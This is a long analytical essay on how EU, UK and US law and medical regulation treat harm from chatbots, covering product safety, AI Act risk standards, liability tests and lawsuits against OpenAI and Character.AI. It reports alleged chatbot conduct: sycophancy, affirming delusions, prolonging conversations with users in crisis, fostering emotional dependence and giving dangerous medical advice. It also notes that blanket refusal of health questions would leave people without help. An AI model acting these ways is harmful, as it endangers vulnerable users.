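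The regulation defines a product as "any item", free or paid for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret this to include intangible items, such as chatbots. The regulation doesn't cover services, but its definition of a product includes items that a business supplies while providing a service. A company would therefore seem to have a weak case for arguing that a chatbot running on its own servers is exempt as a service.

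The regulation also covers psychological harm. According to its preamble, manufacturers of digitally connected products should consider the risk to mental health, especially children's. The non-binding guidelines go further, stating that a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

The regulation does not exclude harm that comes about through a user's decision. The test is whether the use was reasonably foreseeable, and the assessment must consider vulnerable consumers and how long people actually use the product. A company that knows some users confide in its chatbot every night for months could hardly call that use unforeseeable. On this approach, a user's impaired judgement is a reason for more care, whereas on Feldman's approach the law may not cover the harm at all because the user made the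 decision.

The regulation is more lenient than ALARP in one respect. A product is not dangerous merely because a safer design is feasible or a less risky product exists. The launch of GPT-5 would therefore not have made GPT-4o dangerous under the regulation, although it counted heavily against GPT-4o under ALARP. The authorities would have had to show that GPT-4o itself fell short of the regulation's safety standard, though they could still have considered the state of the art as one factor among several.

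The regulation accounts for products that change after sale. Its preamble calls for a new risk assessment when a software update substantially modifies a product in a way that affects safety. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more sycophantic, would be a good candidate for such an assessment.

### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

The General Product Safety Regulation does not apply to risks that a more specific EU law covers. For AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, that law is the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the provision as amended to July 2026, sets out the Act's standard. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable".

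Article 9 covers software by definition, as well as risks to health, which should include mental health. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and the likely effect on people under 18. They must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider could, for instance, decide before release how often its chatbot may affirm a delusion in a set of test conversations. But the Act sets no figures and does not specify who decides whether a residual risk is acceptable. In most cases the provider will decide first, and a national authority may disagree later.

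No chatbot has to meet this standard yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

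Even then, Article 9 may cover some general chatbots but not companionship apps. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, exam marking and access to credit, but not companionship or emotional support. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which is also not binding, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing contradicted those terms. On this reading, a general chatbot could be high-risk because an employer might use it to sort job applications, while an app that only offered friendship to lonely people might not be.

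Existing systems are also exempt until their design changes significantly. Most chatbots change too often to benefit for long, but an old model that a company leaves untouched could stay exempt, and it may have the weakest safeguards.

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which addresses companionship directly. It would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This duty would cover general chatbots as well as companion apps. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, welcomes the move from regulating what a chatbot tells children to regulating how it interacts with them. But he asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for harm that emerges only over time.

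### Reasonableness against "as far as possible"

The wording of Article 9 came out of a dispute about when a provider may stop reducing risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible" and made no allowance for cost. While the institutions were still negotiating, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) that this standard was unworkable and that the law should require only reasonable risk reduction.

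Their main evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law used the same phrase. An international standard had treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep any cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that companies kept weighing costs but hid it, which is a poor basis for trust.

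They also doubt that "as far as possible" avoids value judgements. Since a company can always add one more safeguard, certifiers came to accept the "state of the art" as the stopping point, which in practice meant something like current good industry practice. For AI, that would let standards committees and the largest companies decide when safeguards are sufficient. They cite 2023 reports that Google, to keep up with OpenAI, would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted from AI, a commercial decision that could have shifted the standard for everyone.

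A reasonableness test weighs the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of a precaution, and the precaution's effect on the usefulness of the activity. Speed limits are not five kilometres an hour because that would make driving much less useful. A chatbot that refused every health question would give no dangerous medical advice, but it would be useless to someone trying to understand a blood test. A rule of reducing risk as far as possible, read literally, gives the company no reason to stop short of refusing all such questions.

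Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge a serious weakness in their approach. Weighing harms against benefits is a political judgement, but under the Act a company would make it before release, with a financial interest in the outcome. They suggest favouring precaution where there is uncertainty, with ALARP as a possible compromise, and giving regulators and affected people a say.

The argument for a stopping point is persuasive, but the proposed alternative, like ALARP, suffers from a lack of good estimates of what a safeguard achieves. Device makers usually have clinical evidence, but a chatbot company with only guesses could present almost any decision as reasonable.

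The final text was a compromise in which negotiators kept "technically feasible" from the European Parliament's draft but dropped its requirement that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable and its explicit weighing of safeguards against a system's benefits. They also kept a limit from the Council, which represents national governments, so Article 9 concerns only risks that design or information can "reasonably" reduce. It is therefore unclear whether cost is relevant.

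### Compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with compensation for harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a breach of the safety rules described above can help establish liability.

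The directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. The previous directive, from 1985, left this unclear. Compensation for personal injury now includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which would cover a psychotic episode but not a bad evening after a rude reply. This threshold is much higher than the one Fearnley and colleagues propose for safety assessments, which starts at passing frustration.

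Because the company often holds the evidence, the directive also lets a court order the company to disclose it. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

A user's own decision does not automatically defeat a claim. Courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage, but national courts will have to decide whether a suicidal person's act counts as fault. If a user attacks someone else, the attacker's role does not reduce the company's liability to the victim, but the victim must still show that a defect in the chatbot was a cause.

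Bad advice is the least certain case, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service unconnected with the printed paper. A chatbot company could try the same defence. A claimant could argue in response that the chatbot's software was defective because it composed the advice itself, while the newspaper only printed what a columnist wrote.

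On a plain reading, and leaving aside the difficulty of proving causation, the laws treat the five most commonly alleged harms as follows.

| Alleged harm | US Act, as the CPSC reads it | EU General Product Safety Regulation | Revised EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | No, if the alleged cause is conversation | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | Yes, but the user's fault may reduce compensation |
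| Delusions | No | Yes, as a risk to mental health | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Emotional dependence | No | Probably, if it damages health | Only if it leads to a recognised illness |
| Dangerous medical advice | Probably not | Probably | Doubtful, because information is not a product |
| Violence against others | Probably not | Unclear, since the standard protects "consumers" | Yes, and the attacker's role does not reduce liability |

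### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida drew a similar line between software and information. A mother had sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot on the app contributed to her son's suicide. The two companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim, so the court made no findings about what had happened.

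Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Her ruling did not settle how courts decide whether such a design is defective.

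In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had become seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court reasoned that product liability covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. Missing age checks fall on the product side of this distinction, and a single false statement about a medicine probably falls on the side of ideas. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is harder to classify because it is a feature of the design, but users experience it only through the chatbot's answers.

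The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the chatbot's output much as it covers books and video games. Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. If another court decides differently, as it may well, rules about what a chatbot may discuss would be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than rules on age checks or reminders to take a break.

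Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provides. Character Technologies did not rely on it in this motion. The defence is weaker for a chatbot than for a social network because the company's own software writes the replies. A company could answer that users supply the prompts and, on Character.AI, design many of the characters.

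Claims about design can survive Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court allowed the claim because it concerned Snap's conduct as a designer, not as a publisher. The lawsuit got past this early stage even though the harm also depended on the young users' decision to drive dangerously.

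The Garcia ruling is an early decision by one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

### The UK gap and proposals for new duties

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers chatbots. The revised EU directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review of product liability in 2025.

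*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) concludes that other British laws do not fill the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Smakman works, and the law firm AWO examined four hypothetical cases. In one, a wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse and never directs the user to professional help. The others involve poor financial decisions, wrong legal advice and a companion that gradually shifts a user's political views. In all four, the researchers struggled to find an effective route to redress.

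A threshold can remove protection altogether, as it can for users of the wellbeing assistant. British medical device rules apply only if the maker intends a medical purpose, so a company that advertises "emotional support" will probably avoid them. A user who sues for negligence must show that the developer fell below the standard of care, which nobody has yet defined for such a new product. Data protection law entitles the user to general information about how a company processes personal data, but not to an explanation of how the chatbot behaved in a particular conversation.

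Some American campaigners want legislators to declare that chatbots are products. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) proposes a model law that would make companies liable for a harmful chatbot, as they are for a charger that starts a fire. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products in federal law. Either change would settle whether chatbots count as products, but claimants would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

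A duty of care would instead require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, argues that lawsuits come too late and that parents cannot anticipate every way a chatbot might endanger a child. She cites two bills before Congress that include such a duty. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would apply it to online platforms, and the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would apply it to chatbots. Because a duty of care covers what a company does before anyone is hurt, it is closer to the idea of tolerable risk than product liability is.

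Nonnecke argues that a duty would not stifle innovation, since cars and toys remain large industries after decades of safety rules. This is a fair reply, but carmakers have detailed technical standards to follow, while chatbot companies would have little more than the word "reasonable" until regulators or courts defined it. She also responds to the concern that small firms would suffer, saying courts would be unlikely to hold a start-up to the same standard as a large company. HSE, by contrast, ignores an operator's ability to pay, and the hazard to a suicidal teenager doesn't depend on the company's size.

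Some states may act before Congress does. A Maryland bill proposed in February 2026 would require manufacturers to assess AI toys for child safety before selling them, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Conventus Law reports that it would also forbid companies to market the toys as emotional companions, substitutes for parents, or counsellors. The bill would thus make state officials responsible for the psychological risks that the CPSC declines to assess.

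## Weighing risks against benefits in design-defect cases and in medicine

Unlike the Maryland bill, American product liability law mostly applies after an injury, when the injured person sues and a court decides whether the design was too dangerous given its benefits. Families who blame ChatGPT for a death have now brought dozens of such cases. Medical regulators weigh benefits against risks before sale and have long experience with products that help many patients and may harm a few.

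### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo. The owner's employee, the bargee, had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody on board noticed the leak in time. Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if

B < PL,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. In this case B was the burden of keeping a bargee on board. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand held the owner responsible for part of the loss.

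Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so PL should include only the loss that the precaution would prevent. The formula has no equivalent of ALARP's gross disproportion test, so a company may refuse a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves.

### Two tests for a defective design

Negligence concerns how a company behaved, but under strict product liability even a careful company is liable if a design defect in its product causes an injury. American states use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

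The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the risk-utility test in section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". The official commentary lists factors such as the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of the alternative and its effect on the product's performance. Under the commentary, preventing the plaintiff's injury is not enough if the alternative would introduce other dangers that are just as great.

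Under the older, simpler consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way.

California, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending, allows both tests. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), falling timber had injured a man as he scrambled out of a loader. The state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff could win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff could also show that the product's design had caused the injury, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

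The same court restricted the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car performed in a crash. Jurors may use the test only if they know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. If the answer depends on technical evidence, they must weigh risks and benefits. It is unclear which test would apply to a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people know what talking to one is like, but few know how it should respond to someone in despair who has been talking to it for forty hours.

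### One chatbot under each test

Suppose a chatbot remembers what users tell it and uses those memories to keep conversations going, including with people in distress. An alternative design would detect persistent distress, stop using the memories, wind the conversation down and direct the user to a person who can help. The figures below are invented, except for the US federal value of about $13 million per death prevented.

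Each year a million users have long conversations with the chatbot while in distress. The alternative would prevent 12 deaths among them but lead to two others, because some people would feel abandoned. The net reduction in risk is 10 deaths per million users. Multiplying this by $13 million gives a PL of $130 for each user in distress, or $130 million in total. The alternative would cost the company $50 million a year, so B is less than PL and the company is negligent if it keeps the existing design.

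Like the crisis detector, the alternative would sometimes react to people in no danger, and it would interrupt some distressed users who found the long conversations comforting. If these losses to users come to $100 million a year, the total burden is $150 million and the company is no longer negligent.

A cruder alternative that ended the conversation might prevent the same 12 deaths but cause eight others. PL would then fall to $52 million, barely more than the company's costs if those stayed the same. A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose a design that redirects users than one that ends the conversation.

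Under the risk-utility test, the losses to other users count, so the existing design would pass if everyone accepted the figures. Jurors applying the consumer expectations test would not use the figures. They might well decide that an ordinary person expects a chatbot to stop encouraging a conversation that is making a crisis worse, and so find the design defective.

| Test | Who has to prove what | Do losses to other users count? | Result for the existing design |
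|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | The plaintiff proves that the company was careless | Arguably, as part of the burden | Negligent if only the company's costs count; otherwise not |
| Risk-utility, Restatement | The plaintiff proves that a reasonable alternative existed | Yes | Not defective |
| Risk-utility, California | The plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury; the company proves that its benefits outweigh its risks | Yes | Not defective, if the company can prove the figures |
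| Consumer expectations | The plaintiff proves that the product was less safe than people expect | No | Probably defective |

Jurors could also reach the opposite conclusion about expectations if they think everybody knows that a chatbot keeps talking for as long as someone types. A weakness of this test is that expectations fall as bad news spreads, so a notorious product may be harder to prove defective than one with a good reputation. Advertising that calls a chatbot safe raises expectations.

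### The burden of proof and the benefits to others

In reality, nobody knows whether the alternative would prevent a net 10 deaths, or 20, or none. When the evidence is this poor, the party with the burden of proof is likely to lose. Under the Restatement, the family has that burden and must show that the alternative would have been safer overall. In California, the burden shifts to the company once the family has shown that the design caused the death. The court in *Barker* reasoned that manufacturers hold most of the evidence about what else they could have built and at what cost. This is even truer of chatbots, because the company has the conversations and can test two designs on different groups of users.

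*Barker* also lets jurors judge a design with hindsight. The Restatement considers only foreseeable risks, and *Edwards*, the British mining case, considers only what the owner could have weighed beforehand. The difference is large for a technology that changes as quickly as conversational AI. A jury in 2027 could know far more about how GPT-4o affected users than OpenAI did when it released the model in 2024.

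Benefits to other users count in a risk-utility case only if they come from the disputed feature. In the example, ChatGPT is equally useful for recipes and computer code under either design, so OpenAI could not weigh that value against a death, but it could count the comfort that other people take from long conversations. Hand also looked beyond the owner's expenses when he wrote that a barge must not be "the bargee's prison".

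Weighing risks against benefits is harder to justify when the injured person never used the product. California has allowed bystanders to bring strict liability claims since 1969, but a risk-utility test would still weigh a stranger's death against the enjoyment of users who took no comparable risk. HSE's upper limit on individual risk prevents such a trade in principle, and American product liability has no equivalent.

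### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The complaint describes an alternative design much like the one in the example. It alleges that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, redirected users to safety resources and flagged messages for human review, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If true, that existing use is good evidence that the alternative was feasible. It does not show that stopping a conversation makes a suicidal person safer, because doing so might cause harm that refusing to reproduce song lyrics does not.

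The parents also argue, based on consumer expectations, that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* includes the further allegation that the chatbot did not disengage even as internal self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold. The Center advised the plaintiffs' lawyers, so this is one side's account.

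Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits centrally allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The lawyers petitioned for a single judge to manage the cases together. In the petition, they listed the alleged design defects as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, an insistence on prolonging conversations, and round-the-clock availability that could displace human relationships.

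A judge granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered 12 suits, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raine family opposed it. The judge also put all 12 suits on hold until a coordination judge took over.

That judge is now Ethan Schulman. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group of suits had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There appears to be no ruling yet on whether ChatGPT's design is defective,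 and no trial date.

In a related federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself alleges that ChatGPT played a role in both deaths. The mother's estate is suing separately in state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), his decision concerned the overlap between the two proceedings and did not address the strength of either claim.

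The latest group of private suits dates from 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a fourth. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that he had no history of mental health problems and that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. In two of the others, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Tech Justice Law expects its new cases to join the San Francisco proceedings.

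The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day. Florida had sued in June. That month, a coalition of 42 states also subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user engagement and the treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating with the investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

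The main accusation in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade. This approach avoids most of the difficulties of a design-defect case. A state that proves a company misled consumers need not show that a different design would have saved a particular person, and the product's benefits are a weak defense against a false-advertising claim. Florida also wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, according to the privacy group EPIC.

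### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Claims Journal (2025) reported two of the company's arguments for this: that the teenager had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

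The first argument depends on what "caused" means, since an earlier illness and a chatbot may both contribute to a death. The second could help either side. A hundred referrals are evidence that OpenAI had a safeguard that worked as intended, but also that the conversations continued after the software repeatedly detected a danger, which is the design choice the family is challenging.

OpenAI also blamed the user's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. According to TechSpot, it pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide or self-harm and tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence only if it was too extraordinary for the company to foresee, though less extraordinary misuse can still reduce the damages. A company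 that trains its chatbot to recognise suicidal users will struggle to show that it could not foresee such use, even if its terms prohibit it.

OpenAI's filings also describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agreed that ChatGPT was not a product, the strict liability claims would fail and the families would have to rely on negligence and other claims.

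National Law Review notes that plaintiffs may also find it hard to say what the alternative design would have been, because engineers cannot trace a particular reply to a particular line of code. This is an obstacle if the complaint is about one sentence, but less of one for the defects in the San Francisco petition. A company can limit memory, shorten sessions or send a conversation to a human reviewer without knowing why the model produced a particular reply.

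OpenAI's position is stronger when a user has attacked someone else. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. The company replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A plan to attack strangers may be much harder to recognise than despair, because the user has strong reason to hide it.

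### Benefit and risk before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence before patients are exposed to a product. Under its rules, a medical device is safe if its "probable benefits to health" outweigh "any probable risks" when people use it as intended and with adequate warnings. For drugs, reviewers consider how serious the condition is, what other treatments exist, what the drug achieves, and how doctors can manage its risks, so a side effect that would rule out a cough remedy may be tolerable in a cancer drug.

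The Restatement has a separate rule for prescription drugs and devices, although few courts have adopted it. Under this rule, a design is defective only if a well-informed doctor would not prescribe the product to any class of patients. A drug that is dangerous for most people is therefore not defective if it helps one group enough that a doctor would prescribe it to them. The rule makes sense because doctors can keep the drug from the people it would harm.

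On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed how to apply this system to generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI to treat a mental illness. It gave the committee a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression, then varied the case by removing the prescription, extending the product to people without a diagnosis, and offering it to children.

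Committee members saw a possible benefit for patients who cannot get a therapist. They also worried that a chatbot might miss signs of suicidal thinking or make symptoms worse, and they discussed clinical trials, human oversight and monitoring after release. The committee is only advisory and took no vote. It discussed products that their makers claim can treat an illness. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the FDA's authority, as it does under the British device rules, because its maker claims no medical purpose.

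### The 2004 warning on antidepressants

Antidepressants for young people are a useful comparison because the feared harm was suicidal behaviour, which is also a symptom of depression. By 2003, trial data had raised concern that some of the drugs increased this behaviour. The FDA had specialists at Columbia University reclassify the incidents recorded in the trials without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

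The FDA then pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No participant died by suicide. An advisory panel voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and the FDA ordered one in October 2004. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

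Because the trials also measured improvement, researchers could compare the harm with the benefit. Bridge and colleagues (JAMA, 2007) pooled 27 trials in young people. In the depression trials, 61% of patients improved on a drug and 50% on a placebo. Across all the conditions studied, the drugs raised the rate of suicidal thoughts or attempts by 0.7 percentage points, a smaller increase than the FDA had found with fewer trials and a different method. On these figures, if 1,000 depressed young people took a drug instead of a placebo, about 110 more would improve and about seven more would have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide.

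The warnings may have done harm. Lu and colleagues (2014), in the BMJ, followed about 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults in American health plans. By the second year after the warnings and the publicity around them, antidepressant use was 31% below its previous trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. The study used one category of medical emergency as a stand-in for suicide attempts, and it rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change significantly.

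Critics, including Barber and colleagues in the same journal, replied that this category included accidents and missed most self-harm, and that other national data showed no rise in suicide attempts. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) had earlier linked falling prescriptions to a 14% rise in youth suicide in the United States between 2003 and 2004. Critics of that study pointed out that most of the fall in prescriptions came after that rise.

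Researchers still disagree about the warnings. Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in Health Affairs, reviewed the 11 studies with the strongest designs and concluded that the warnings had reduced care and increased suicidal behaviour and deaths. They recommended replacing the boxed warning with something less alarming. Spielmans and colleagues (2020) had defended the warning, arguing that randomised trials are better evidence than population trends, which many other things can affect.

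The fall in treatment is well established, but its effect on suicide remains uncertain. The studies measured different things, so both sides could be partly right. The drugs may make some young patients suicidal in the first weeks, and the warning may have kept others from treatment they needed. A prominent warning on a chatbot might similarly protect some users and lead others to give up the only place where they talked about their problems.

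### What a general-purpose chatbot lacks

Regulators debating antidepressants at least had trial results to consult. A drug also has an indication, the condition it is approved to treat, which determines which benefits count. A general-purpose chatbot has no indication, so its company can describe it as a writing tool when a regulator asks about therapy and as a comfort to lonely people when a court asks about benefits.

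A chatbot also has no prescribed dose. A drug label specifies how many milligrams to take and for how long, but chatbot users decide for themselves whether to talk for five minutes or all night. Counting hours would not fully measure exposure, because a chatbot with memory may bring something a user said in March into a conversation in June. Nobody has established how the risk changes with the amount or kind of use.

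In one trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot, Heinz and colleagues (2025, NEJM AI) gave Therabot to 106 adults with symptoms of mental illness and put another 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% over four weeks in the chatbot group, more than in the waiting-list group. But staff monitored the conversations, and the trial was far too small to measure rare harms. Even if none of the 106 people came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The result is also weak evidence about a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't designed as a treatment and is used without supervision.

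Finally, a chatbot has no prescriber to decide who should use it and notice if it is doing harm. The 2004 antidepressant labelling recommended weekly face-to-face visits for the first four weeks. In another lawsuit against OpenAI, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A doctor changing her prescription would normally have known her history and arranged to see her again.

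## Baselines and counterfactual harm

It is fair to call a chatbot dangerous compared with a doctor only if the user would otherwise have consulted one. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their medication might instead have searched the web, asked a neighbour or asked nobody. A claim that a chatbot harmed or helped somebody therefore needs a baseline, meaning a situation or rate to compare the outcome with. The choice of baseline matters most when people argue that a company is responsible for few of the deaths among its users, or that its product saves more people than it hurts.

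### Four baselines for one conversation

Counterfactual harm is the difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened without the product. If A is how well the person actually fared and B is how well they would have fared in the baseline,

harm = B − A if B is greater than A, and otherwise zero.

An action benefits someone if it leaves them better off than the baseline would have. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a technical paper on how to define harm, requires a default action to be specified before any harm can be calculated, and the default need not be doing nothing. Doctors usually compare a treatment with no treatment or a placebo, but they may also compare it with a rival treatment, so whether a pill counts as harmful can depend on the comparison. The paper considers using whichever default makes the harm largest, but finds the results undesirable in all its examples.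 Under that rule, a chatbot company would have harmed every user whom a better service could have helped more.

A hypothetical man tells a chatbot late one night that he has thought about suicide. The chatbot talks with him for two hours, gives him a helpline number once and often agrees with his bleak view of his life. Suppose that 20 out of every 10,000 people who have such a conversation die by suicide within a year. The table compares this rate with four possible baselines: a world without chatbots, the man's likely alternative to the chatbot, a safer chatbot, and the care that the company owes him. All the figures are invented.

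| Baseline | Deaths per 10,000 | The conversation counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbots, averaged over whatever people would do instead | 20 | No harm |
| Likely substitute: nobody | 25 | A benefit |
| Likely substitute: a search engine | 20 | No harm |
| Likely substitute: a friend | 15 | A harm |
| Likely substitute: a helpline | 14 | A harm |
| Likely substitute: a therapist | 13 | A harm |
| A safer chatbot | 12 | A harm |
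| Care owed, if the company must only avoid leaving him worse off than if he were alone | 25 | A benefit |
| Care owed, if the chatbot must do as well as a helpline | 14 | A harm |

The baseline assumes that, without chatbots, 40% of these people would have talked to nobody, 25% would have used a search engine, 20% would have called a friend, 5% a helpline and 10% a therapist. A study that compared only total deaths would find no effect, even though the chatbot reduces deaths from 10 to eight among the 4,000 people who would have talked to nobody and raises them from five to seven among the 3,500 who would have turned to another person.

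It is hard to know which substitute a user would have chosen, even when one was available. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on a woman who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Without the chatbot, she might have told one of them or told nobody, and the answers in the table are opposite for those two possibilities.

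The human alternatives also carry risks. Insel, a psychiatrist who used to direct the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes in *Chatbot Safety* that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, and that most deny any suicidal intent when a clinician asks. He also finds little evidence that displaying a helpline number works. In the one study he cites, about a third of users said they would follow it up, but nobody checked how many did.

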